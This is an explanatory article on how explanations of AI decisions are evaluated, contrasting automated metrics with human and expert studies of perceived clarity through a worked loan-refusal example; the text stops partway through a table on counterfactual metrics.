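# Testing explanations with domain experts: why automated metrics do not establish perceived clarity

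## How explanations of AI decisions are evaluated

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. Modern systems such as neural networks compute an answer through millions or billions of small calculations, and nobody can simply read the reasons for a decision from them. A loan officer, or the person whose loan the bank turned down, may still want those reasons. Researchers therefore build methods that supply an explanation, which can be anything that accounts for the output to a person, such as a rule, a list of the factors that counted most, an image with the important parts coloured in, or a few sentences of text.

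Researchers can evaluate an explanation by asking people to judge it or by using an automated metric, which is a score calculated by a computer. Most published evaluations use metrics, and readers often take a good score as a sign that people find the explanations clear, meaning easy to understand. Because the score is calculated without asking people, it may or may not support that conclusion.

### One refused loan, four explanations

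Suppose a bank's AI system refuses a loan to an applicant who earns 24,000 a year and owes 13,000. The bank could account for the refusal in several ways:

- A rule: if income is below 30,000 and debt is above 10,000, refuse the loan.
- A feature list: income 0.6, debt 0.4, years in current job 0.0 (the numbers stand for how much each factor weighed in the decision).
- A counterfactual, which describes a change that would have reversed the decision: with a debt of 10,000 or less, the applicant would have got the loan.
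- A sentence of prose: "The applicant already owes a good deal for someone on this income, so the bank cannot lend more."

All four explanations describe the same refusal, but a reader can do different things with each. Someone who has read the rule can work out that an applicant with an income of 28,000 and a debt of 9,000 gets the loan, assuming the bank has no other ground for refusing. The feature list doesn't allow this, because it leaves out the thresholds and the fact that both conditions must hold. The counterfactual gives the applicant one change to act on but omits others, such as an income of 30,000, that would also have worked. The prose is probably the most pleasant to read, but a reader couldn't use it to predict the next decision.

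A rule that explains one loan decision could also describe the bank's whole lending policy, while a counterfactual concerns one applicant. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call explanations of general patterns global and explanations of a single decision local. Their example of a local explanation is one for a rejected loan application.

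Explanations take many more forms than these four. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, sorted 312 papers that introduced an explanation method, using 14 categories, of which feature importance (the feature list above) was the most common. They gave counterfactuals no category of their own because a counterfactual answers a different question but still has to be presented as a rule, a text or some other format. For images, the usual form is a heatmap, which colours the regions that most influenced the output. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies of AI systems that read scans. In 305 of them, the researchers explained the model only after training it, and 163 of those used heatmaps or similar pictures.

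Explaining a model after training it, called post hoc explanation, can produce an inaccurate explanation. If the bank really decides by the rule, the rule is both the model and its explanation. But if a neural network makes the decisions and an engineer fits the rule to it afterwards, the rule may describe the network inaccurately, and the applicant can't tell this from reading the rule.

### With experts, with lay people, with nobody

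Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed the three-level scheme that most of the field still uses to sort evaluations. The levels differ in who takes part and how close the task is to the real one.

In application-grounded evaluation, domain experts (people trained and practising in the field the decision belongs to) do the real task. At the bank, loan officers would work through real applications with and without the explanation, and the researchers would count, for example, how many mistaken refusals they caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim's example is doctors making diagnoses. They allow a shortened or partial version of the task because expert time is scarce, and they want a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by humans help other humans with the same task. They regard success as strong evidence because the experiment directly tests what the system is for.

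Human-grounded evaluation replaces the experts with lay people and the real task with a simpler one that keeps its essence. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three such tests. In a binary forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input and predict the system's output, whether or not that output is right. For the loan rule, they would read about the applicant with 28,000 and 9,000 and answer "granted". In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change for the output to change. The simulation tests have right and wrong answers, while a forced choice records only a preference. Human-grounded evaluation suits general questions, such as which kind of explanation people understand best when they have little time.

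Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a formal property as a proxy for a quality that is harder to measure. For the loan rule, the proxy might be length, so a rule with two conditions would count as simple. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this approach most appropriate once someone has validated the type of model or the proxy, for instance in experiments with people. They also accept it for methods that are not yet mature and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. In both of their examples of good practice at this level, they note in parentheses the assumption that someone has run the human experiments.

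Nauta and colleagues collected serious arguments for using automated metrics. Metrics take little effort to compute, and small changes to a method's settings can generate thousands of different explanations, far more than any user study could test. User studies are also hard to replicate or compare. And people tend to favour simple explanations that match their expectations, so they may give a low rating to an accurate explanation of a model that behaves strangely. If the bank's network had learned to refuse loans by postcode without anyone noticing, a correct explanation would look odd to a loan officer, who might well rate it poorly.

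That last argument is a good one when the question is whether an explanation matches the model. It doesn't apply to whether readers find the explanation clear, because that has to be measured by their reactions. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* that nothing guarantees that automated measures reflect people's preferences. Doshi-Velez and Kim advised matching the type of evaluation to the claim. By their standard, a paper that claims only to find shorter rules can count conditions, but a paper that claims to help loan officers needs to test its explanations with loan officers, or at least with people doing a closely related task.

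### How often researchers ask people

The starkest figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Working with a professional librarian over three months, they searched Scopus, a large database of scientific literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They then kept only those whose title or abstract had a word like "human" or "user" just before a word like "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". That left 253. Three people scored each paper by hand and set aside 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 had tested their method with people in some form and 109 had not. The 128 make up 0.7% of the 18,254. In a news story from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, Suh recalls expecting 40%, or perhaps 30% on a pessimistic day. (The story gives the count as 126; the paper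 has 128.)

The 0.7% is almost certainly too low. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it missed user studies described only in the body of a paper. The search terms also did not include the word "study", so it missed abstracts that mention a "user study" but use none of the listed phrases. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* analyses far more explainable-AI papers with user studies, 607 in all, though it criticises the quality of most of them. Suh and colleagues anticipated some of this and pointed out that even if their search had missed nine in ten such papers, the share would rise only to 7%. The 109 may be more telling, because nearly half of the papers that mentioned human evaluation or feedback in their title or abstract had not tested the explanations on anyone. Some researchers argued that their method was explainable by design, while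 others compared its output with labels that people had written earlier.

Counts based on whole papers from the main conferences are higher. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers published at twelve large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 22% included a user study, and 23% of those studies involved domain experts, or about one paper in twenty overall. A third of the papers offered only hand-picked examples. The share with user studies stayed at around 20% throughout, while the share with quantitative evaluation rose slightly.

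Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, in 2023 and 2024. About 11% included a user study, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness, meaning whether the explanation accurately reflects what the model relied on. They checked only 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the 11% is approximate. It also can't be compared directly with the 22% in Nauta and colleagues' survey, which covered different conferences and counted only papers with a new method. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that user studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, which they left out.

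User studies of explanations often don't report how much the participants knew about the subject. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 user studies with between 3 and 680 participants. Only 57 reported participants' knowledge of the field, and 35 of these had domain experts. For the other 64, readers cannot tell whether the judgements came from people who knew the subject.

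Evaluation is quite different in cancer imaging, a literature that surveys of machine learning conferences barely cover. Of the 371 studies that Fotopoulos and colleagues reviewed, 178 reported no check of the explanations. Among the 193 that reported one, 104 relied on experts or users, mostly radiologists and other clinicians, and 74 combined several kinds of check, usually expert feedback and a quantitative measure. Only 10 relied on computed metrics alone, and 8 compared the explanations with established clinical knowledge. These categories overlap slightly.

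Part of the difference probably comes from who does the research. A team building a tool for reading mammograms is likely to have a radiologist at hand, while a team with a new general-purpose method has no particular expert to ask. Part of it also comes from how studies were counted. Fotopoulos and colleagues dropped studies that mentioned explainability only superficially, and they counted interviews, reader surveys and usability tests as validation even where the researchers had not called them that. The clinicians in these studies mainly judged whether an explanation agreed with their own diagnostic reasoning. A heatmap that highlights the tumour passes that test whether or not it helps the radiologist understand the system. The computed checks were weaker still, because most of the metrics, such as the area under the curve (a standard measure of how well a model separates sick from healthy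 cases), scored the model's predictions and not its explanations.

### Correlation and agreement

To compare a metric with people's ratings, researchers usually report a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1. For example, a study might compare computed scores for explanations of loan decisions with readers' average clarity ratings. A coefficient near 1 means that explanations with higher scores also got higher ratings. A coefficient near 0 means that the score is of little or no use for predicting the rating, and a negative one means that explanations with higher scores tended to get lower ratings. Pearson's coefficient uses the scores and ratings themselves, while Spearman's uses only their order. Squaring Pearson's coefficient gives the share of the variation in ratings that is associated with the score, so a coefficient of 0.5 corresponds to a quarter of the variation.

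The readers may not agree with one another, however, and that calls for a different family of statistics. Raw percentages mislead here, because people who answer at random will sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when two people sort the same items into categories:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two loan officers label the same 100 explanations "clear" or "unclear". Each calls 80 of them clear, and they give the same label to 80 of the 100. If each had said "clear" at random 80% of the time, they would be expected to agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the items, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two raters.

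Krippendorff's alpha also equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, but it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It can weight disagreements by size, so that ratings of 4 and 5 count as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. Krippendorff recommended an alpha of at least 0.80 and allowed tentative conclusions down to 0.667.

The intraclass correlation, used for numerical ratings, is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the explanations rather than from differences between raters or noise. Its absolute-agreement version is lower when one rater is always stricter than another, while its consistency version ignores such differences. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both, because a consistency value well above the absolute one reveals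 a systematic bias between raters. Researchers can also report the coefficient for a single rater or for the average of several, and the coefficient for the average is nearly always higher.

The choice among these statistics can matter a lot. Suppose one loan officer rates the clarity of four explanations 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a more generous colleague rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| Statistic | Value | Why |
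|---|---|---|
| Pearson or Spearman correlation | 1.00 | The ratings rise together |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 | The constant gap does not count |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.77 | The constant gap counts |
| Krippendorff's alpha (numerical ratings) | 0.71 | Every pair differs, but only by one point |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | The officers never gave the same rating |

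Four items are far too few for a real study, but the arithmetic is the same with four hundred.

Researchers often describe agreement scores in words. The most familiar labels for kappa are those of Landis and Koch, which *Reliability of radiotherapist assessment for radiation induced skin-toxicity* uses: up to 0.20 is slight agreement, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. For the intraclass correlation, *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* follows Koo and Li, who call values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and higher ones excellent. These labels are conventions, and they conflict. *Classification of distal radius fractures in children* presents three scales for kappa side by side. The two loan officers' kappa of 0.38 is "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale but "poor"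 on Svanholm's.

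## Perceived clarity and the notions it is confused with

Two loan officers can disagree about whether an explanation is clear because one understood it better, or because they mean different things by "clear". For example, one may be rating how easy the sentences are to read, while the other is rating whether the bank's reason is a good one. Kappa will be low in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

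Perceived clarity is how easy a reader says an explanation is to understand, so researchers can only measure it by asking. It depends on the reader. "The debt-to-income ratio exceeds 0.5" is clear to a loan officer, but an applicant who has never seen the term may find it unclear. An average rating of 4.2 out of 5 therefore means little without a description of the readers.

Perceived clarity is also narrower than the feeling of understanding an AI system. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), the report of a research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, defines perceived understanding as how well users think they understand the model, its outputs and the explanations of it. Those are three different objects. An applicant can find the sentence about her debt clear and still know that she does not understand how the bank's system works. At the same seminar, Timo Speith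 of the University of Bayreuth reported finding nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI in 160 publications, and argued that evaluators should pay more attention to which object they are measuring.

People confuse clarity with at least seven other notions. For each, the table gives a clear explanation of the refused loan that falls short in that respect.

| Notion | What it concerns | Clear, and yet... |
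|---|---|---|
| Actual understanding | What the reader can do with the explanation | An applicant reads the feature list (income 0.6, debt 0.4) and concludes that the bank refuses everyone with a low income |
| Informativeness | What the explanation adds to what the reader knew | "We refused the loan because the application did not meet our conditions" |
| Plausibility | How sensible the reason seems to the reader | "The system refuses applicants from this postcode" strikes the loan officer as absurd |
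| Faithfulness | Whether the explanation matches what the model relied on | An engineer fits the income-and-debt rule to a network that really decides by postcode |
| Satisfaction | Whether the reader is content with the explanation | "Your debt is too high" leaves the applicant wanting to know by how much |
| Usefulness | Whether the explanation helps with the reader's goal | "You would have got the loan if you were ten years younger" |
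| Trust | Whether the reader has confidence in the system | The loan officer learns about the postcode and loses confidence in the system |

An explanation can also be faithful without being clear. A printout of every calculation in the bank's network would be completely faithful, but no reader would call it clear.

### How researchers word the question

Researchers usually measure clarity with a Likert item, a statement that participants rate their agreement with, often on a five- or seven-point scale. One of the plainest is "the explanation is easy to understand", which Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) used in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. It concerns the explanation itself, and readers answer only for themselves. Other wordings are less closely tied to the explanation or to the reader's own understanding.

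Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, asked participants "How comprehensible was this explanation" and defined a comprehensible text as one that they found vivid, in which they could tell essential from unimportant information, and whose statements they could check for consistency, understand and connect. Someone who finds a text vivid but can't tell whether it contradicts itself can't express both judgments in one answer. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had participants rate the statement "The agent's explanations helped me understand the scenarios better", which is about the task. Stumpf and colleagues quote an item from earlier work, "I understand the admission algorithm", which is about the system.

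Questions about how a system works are also ambiguous. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker wants instructions, and would be surprised to hear about short-range radio waves. Similarly, a loan officer who agrees that she knows how the bank's system works may mean only that she knows how to operate it.

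A single item is quick to answer and its meaning is fairly plain, but one careless answer can distort the result. Scales with several items reduce that effect but may mix several notions in one score. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) proposed the Explanation Satisfaction Scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. The scale covers more than perceived understanding, although they define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. They drew the items from a longer list of attributes: understandability, feeling of satisfaction, sufficiency of detail, completeness, usefulness, accuracy and trustworthiness. The eight-item version in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) includes "Through the explanation, I know how the machine learner works", along with statements that the explanation is satisfying, has sufficient detail, seems complete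 and is useful to the reader's goals. None of these is about whether the explanation itself is easy to understand.

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, adapted their System Causability Scale partly from a widely used usability questionnaire. The scale has ten statements, each rated on five points. Four of them, as listed in *APOLLO* (2024) for a study of phishing warnings, concern understanding. They state that the reader understood the explanations in the context of their work, needed no support to understand them, found that they helped with understanding causality, and thinks that "most people would learn to understand the explanations very quickly". The last of these requires the reader to guess how other people would react. The other six cover matters such as whether the explanations arrived in time, contradicted one another or needed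 more references.

To get the score, researchers add up the ten answers and divide by 50. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.2, although the range is usually described as 0 to 1. The bigger problem is that people who understood the explanations and people who didn't can get the same score. Suppose one group of doctors answers 5 to the four statements about understanding and 3 to the other six. Their total is 20 + 18 = 38, and their score is 0.76. A second group answers 2 to the statements about understanding and 5 to the rest. Their total is 8 + 30 = 38, so their score is also 0.76, although by their own account they didn't understand the explanations.

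Looking at individual answers avoids this, and Stumpf and colleagues recommend it over totals. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), participants rated two of the statements about understanding positively, but the researchers also saw signs that people and the model reached decisions in different ways.

It also matters who gives the rating. XAITK's *Explanation Goodness Checklist*, part of an online toolkit for explainable AI, lists "clear and understandable" as a mark of a good explanation. The checklist is meant for researchers or domain experts who judge the explanation in advance, outside any real use. An expert who ticks that box on behalf of loan applicants is predicting what they will find clear, and they may disagree.

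Understandability, trust, completeness and satisfaction are easy to confuse because their ratings often rise and fall together, as they mostly did for the counterfactuals in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025). Experiments with deliberately bad explanations are a good way to find out when the ratings diverge.

### Explanations that add nothing

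A placebic explanation is text that has the form of an explanation but gives no information about the decision. Shymanski and colleagues recruited 189 people online and divided them into three groups of 63. Participants had to choose the age at which fictional Americans should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to get the most money over their lifetimes. They practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each one. The first group got nothing more, while the second also got a placebic explanation from an "AI agent", for example that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. The third got what the researchers call an actionable explanation, which gave a reason that would apply to other cases, for example that this person will live long and so gains by filing later for higher monthly payments. Everyone then solved ten new cases without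 help, for a bonus.

The group given actionable explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for the group without explanations. The difference between actionable and placebic explanations was statistically significant. The difference between actionable explanations and none was significant for the bonuses people earned, but not quite for the size of their errors. Yet the two groups given explanations were within half a point of each other in satisfaction with the agent, on a seven-point scale.

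This is weaker evidence about clarity than it first seems. The satisfaction score came from three statements, one of which was "I enjoyed the AI agent", and the researchers did not ask whether the explanations were clear. The statements closest to clarity, including the one about understanding the scenarios better, went into a separate score for explanatory power. The researchers could not establish that the two groups differed on that score, or that they were equal. People who made smaller errors on the test also tended to give higher scores for explanatory power, with a correlation of −0.32 between error and score, which means the two share about a tenth of their variation. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people who got placebic explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than people who got no explanation.

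Placebic explanations are a hard case for clarity because they can be easy to understand without being informative. A reader could correctly rate the sentence about filing at 70 as very clear and still learn nothing from it.

Trust can be misplaced in a similar way. Shymanski and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Malin Eiband and colleagues in which users found a system that recommended healthy choices more trustworthy when it gave an explanation, whether real or placebic. But in another experiment they cite, by Nourani and colleagues, confidence differed significantly between people who saw meaningful heatmaps and people who saw meaningless ones.

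### Words that readers cannot follow

Cruz and Lombrozo asked a question close to clarity and a separate one about satisfaction. They ran nine experiments with a total of 6,698 people. In each of the first three, about 730 participants read explanations of three unfamiliar phenomena, such as a link between scented candles and bladder cancer. One explanation used plain words, one added technical terms to the plain words, and one replaced plain words with technical terms. Participants rated each explanation on seven-point scales.

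The three experiments differed in how good the explanations were. The first used circular explanations, which only restated what they were supposed to explain: burning the candles changes how bladder cells replicate, and this leads to bladder cancer. The jargon versions added "base excision repair", a process by which cells mend their DNA, to the same empty sentence. The second experiment used partial explanations, and the third used complete ones that described each step from cause to effect. The table shows how many points higher or lower the ratings were with jargon than with the plain version.

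| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon instead of plain words | Comprehensibility, jargon instead of plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | −0.10 (not significant) | +0.40 | −0.48 |
| Partial | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.60 | −0.31 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.55 | −0.39 | −0.83 |

Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying, but when it replaced plain words, it also made them harder to understand. It had only harmful effects on better explanations.

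Cruz and Lombrozo think that lay readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the technical term fills it. When they tested this, participants reported seeing fewer gaps in circular explanations with jargon than in those without. The effect persisted when invented terms such as "dryholysis" replaced the real ones, so readers can't have been learning anything from the words. It shrank after people wrote their own explanations. In an experiment with 512 participants, each person rated two circular explanations, explained both phenomena themselves and then rated the originals again. Satisfaction with the jargon version fell by 0.42 points, while satisfaction with the plain version rose by 0.13.

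Asking about comprehensibility was useful here because readers reported that the jargon made the text harder to follow even when it left them more satisfied. Researchers who had asked only about satisfaction would have picked the worse explanation. The result is specific to these readers, however. A molecular biologist might find "base excision repair" clearer than the plain wording, and Cruz and Lombrozo expect a better-informed or more sceptical population to respond differently.

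### Feeling that one understands

People also misjudge how well they understand things when they have no explanation in front of them. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiments by Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in which participants learned to use a seven-point scale and then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. The overestimate was larger for causal mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that easy access to outside sources, including AI, may strengthen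 the illusion, since people may count what they could look up as something they know.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, used a similar procedure for explanations of AI. Their participants played private lenders on a fictional lending website and saw, for each loan request, an AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The explanation was a feature list in which each fact about the borrower had a red background if it raised the estimate and a blue one if it lowered it. Participants rated their understanding of the model on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant they could name the facts the model used, 4 meant they understood which facts mattered more than others, and 7 meant they understood the weight of each value and how the values interacted.

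The 107 online participants first spent a few minutes with a table of predictions and no explanations, then rated their understanding of the model at 4.33 on average. With coloured explanations, the average rose to 4.75. It changed little after they wrote down how the model worked (4.61) and after they answered eight questions about what it would predict (4.63). Then the researchers showed them their results, and the average fell to 3.64, lower than before they had seen any explanation. On average they had answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Another 40 people did the study with a moderator present and averaged 2.85 correct answers. Their average rating fell earlier, from 4.60 to 3.95, after they wrote down how the model worked.

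Some of this drop is expected, since anyone who has just learned that they got three of eight questions right will think less of their understanding. The test was also hard, because most questions asked people to pick the correct risk band from five. The ratings given before the results are more informative, because people who had just struggled through eight questions still placed themselves above the middle of the scale.

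These people overestimated their understanding of the whole model because they thought a handful of clear local explanations showed how it behaves in general. Each coloured row concerned only one borrower, and if the participants found the rows clear, they may well have been right.

### Clear and misread

Xuan and colleagues looked for misunderstandings of the explanations themselves. They used models simple enough to explain exactly, so misreadings could not be caused by unfaithful explanations. Their 200 participants were from the UK, and about four in five knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation for a system that estimates a person's risk of disease: a bar chart of how important each health measurement is to the model overall, a picture showing how the prediction changes as two measurements vary (a decision surface), a counterfactual,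 and the model itself as a tree or an equation. For each explanation, they judged two statements as true, false or "cannot infer from the explanation". Only the first could be judged true or false from the explanation. For example, the bar chart ranks the measurements but doesn't show whether a higher value raises or lowers the risk, so a reader can't tell from it how gaining weight would change the risk.

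When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, 85% of answers were right for the decision surface, 68% for the bar chart, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the model itself. Participants also rated the decision surface and the bar chart as the easiest to understand, so the clarity ratings were in line with how well people read the information shown. When the explanation didn't give enough information, people did best with the counterfactual, but only 39% recognised that they couldn't tell, which is not much better than guessing among three answers. People who wrongly thought they could tell were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't, and the difference was significant for the bar chart and for the model itself.

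Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people find easy are also the ones that mislead them most, but their results only partly support this. The two easy explanations misled people more than the counterfactual did, but did not differ significantly from the model itself, which people found hard. Four kinds of explanation are also too few to establish a general law. The evidence is stronger that readers of all four kinds often failed to notice what was missing, even when the explanation was rated easy to understand.

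A later experiment, *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), improved readers' understanding to see whether their ratings would rise too. It explained a credit decision to 316 people using either a feature list or a curve showing how the score would change with one factor. Some of them could also question a chatbot, which pointed out when the explanation couldn't answer their question and then supplied another that could. Everyone then took a test without the chatbot, with "cannot tell from this explanation" as a possible answer. For the feature list, people who had used the chatbot got 76% of the answers right, compared with 49% for those who had seen only the explanation. For the curve, the figures were 72% and 40%.

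Ratings of "this explanation is easy to understand" were slightly higher in the chatbot groups, but the difference wasn't significant. This makes some sense, since everyone was rating the same picture. Participants did rate the chatbot as significantly more useful than a simpler version that pointed out the limits without explaining further. A researcher who collected only clarity ratings would have missed a gain of about 30 percentage points in actual understanding.

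### Ratings with and without a test

Shymanski and colleagues conclude from results like these that researchers should not rely on users' ratings without an objective measure, such as a test score. The evidence supports this conclusion for claims about understanding. The lenders in Chromik and colleagues' experiment thought they understood well until their answers were marked, and the readers of the health charts were often most confident where they were wrong.

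The rule is too strict for claims about clarity itself. If a bank wants to know whether applicants find its letters easy to understand, the applicants' ratings are the direct measure. A test can't replace them, because an applicant might answer every question correctly after struggling through the letter three times. Ratings of ease or comprehensibility also changed sensibly in the experiments that included them, falling for jargon and rising for the charts that people read more accurately. Researchers go wrong when they use such a rating to measure understanding, or when they ask about satisfaction and report the answer as clarity.

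Even a bank that cares only about clarity would learn something from a short test of actual understanding. Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring perceived and actual understanding together, because people who overestimate their understanding of a system may rely on it too much, and people who underestimate their understanding may not use it enough. What to measure also depends on the purpose. For someone auditing a system, they rank actual understanding and faithfulness among the most important measures and leave out perceived understanding.

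None of the participants in Shymanski and colleagues' experiment had training in machine learning, and hardly any knew much about the subject. The researchers cite some evidence that ratings from experts in the field are worth more, and they call for more research. A loan officer is better placed than an applicant to notice that an explanation leaves out the thresholds. But technical training alone doesn't seem to be enough. Chromik and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists and machine learning engineers took visual explanations at face value and failed to use them to find problems in the data or the model.

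## What automated metrics measure

The score from an automated metric can only reflect what goes into its formula. The table lists the main families.

| Family | What the computer needs | What the score should capture |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion (sufficiency, comprehensiveness, infidelity) | The model, the input and the explanation | Faithfulness |
| Counterfactual (sparsity, proximity, closeness) | The real case, the altered case and sometimes past cases | Whether the change is small and realistic |
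| Word overlap (BLEU, ROUGE) | The explanation and a reference text | Similar wording |
| Embedding similarity (BERTScore, BLEURT) | The same two texts and a trained language model | Similar meaning |
| Fluency (perplexity) | The explanation and a language model | Natural wording |

The middle column includes nobody who reads the explanation. Researchers also count the conditions in a rule, and some now prompt a language model to rate explanations as a person would.

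### Deletion metrics

If an explanation names the parts of the input that led to a decision, the model should reach the same decision from those parts alone and become less sure of it without them. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that highlight passages of text to justify their answers, turned this into two formulas:

comprehensiveness = p(whole input) − p(input without the highlighted parts)

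sufficiency = p(whole input) − p(highlighted parts alone)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. A high comprehensiveness score is good but, confusingly, so is a low sufficiency score, because it means that p drops little when the model is given only the highlights.

Suppose the bank uses a neural network, which gives our applicant (income 24,000, debt 13,000) a 0.90 probability of refusal, and the explanation highlights income and debt. An engineer can't delete a number from a loan application, so she replaces it with a typical applicant's value. When she replaces everything except income and debt, the probability of refusal falls to 0.82, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08. When she replaces only income and debt, it falls to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. Both scores are good, since sufficiency should be low and comprehensiveness high.

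Suppose instead that the network decides mostly by postcode. It might give 0.40 from income and debt alone, and 0.85 from the application without them. Sufficiency is then 0.50 and comprehensiveness 0.05, which are both bad. An explanation that highlights nothing also fails, since its comprehensiveness is always 0.

Deletion metrics are best at distinguishing real explanations from random ones. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, tested how well six of these metrics do this. For each combination of model and dataset, they built 8,000 pairs, each with an explanation from an established method and a set of random importance scores for the same text. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness gave the better score to the real explanation in 74% to 77% of pairs on average, and each needed only five runs of the model. Another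 metric, which adds the words back one by one, did about as well but needed 87 runs on average. The weakest metric, which checks only whether removing the top word changes the model's answer, picked out the real explanation in about one pair in ten, mainly because removing one word seldom changes the answer.

An error in one pair out of four matters little to a researcher comparing two methods over thousands of cases, but it matters more to a bank checking one applicant's letter.

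Deletion scores can also mislead because a text with words missing doesn't look like ordinary text, and the model may be reacting to its strangeness. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) exploited this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They raised comprehensiveness on film reviews by 0.59 on average without changing the predictions or explanations for the original reviews. With this trick, even random highlights scored higher than highlights from real methods did without it. A good deletion score is therefore weak evidence if the developer had a reason to optimise it.

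Papers also use the same name for different calculations. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so the loan explanation would score −0.08 instead of 0.08. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, subtract the drop from 1 and then rescale the result so that a blank input scores 0. If a blank application had a refusal probability of 0.30, the explanation would score (0.92 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 0.87. The same explanation could therefore score 0.08, −0.08 or 0.87, and higher is better only on the last two scales.

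Feature lists can be tested more strictly, because they also show how much each feature counted. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes in the model's output. Under the bank's simple rule (refuse if income is below 30,000 and debt is above 10,000), the output is 1 for a refusal and 0 for a loan. The feature list gave income 0.6, debt 0.4 and years in current job 0.0. Replacing either the income or the debt with a typical approved applicant's reverses the refusal, a change of 1 where the list predicted 0.6 for income and 0.4 for debt. Replacing the years in current job changes nothing, as predicted. Infidelity is (0.16 + 0.36 + 0) / 3, or about 0.17. A list that gave income 1, debt 1 and job 0 would get a perfect score of 0.

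### Counterfactual metrics

The most basic test of a counterfactual is whether the model changes its decision for the altered case. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) ran a standard generator on 1,625 mushrooms that a model had classified as edible or poisonous, and it found a valid counterfactual for only 755. An automatic check can discard the failures before anyone reads them.

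For valid counterfactuals, Liedeker and colleagues give these definitions, where x is the real case and x′ the altered one:

sparsity = the number of features that differ between x and x′

proximity = the sum of |xᵢ − xᵢ′| over all features, once they are on a common scale

closeness = the average distance from x′ to its nearest neighbours in the training data (they use five)

Lower scores are better on all three metrics. This is sensible because people can take in one change more easily than six, and a small change is usually easier to make.

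Suppose the bank's network also uses revolving utilisation, which is the share of a customer's credit card limit that is currently in use. Debt ranges from 0 to 40,000 and utilisation from 0 to 100%, and both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The bank could give the applicant either of two counterfactuals:

| You would have got the loan with... | Sparsity | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| a debt of 10,000 instead of 13,000 | 1 | 3,000 / 40,000 = 0.075 |
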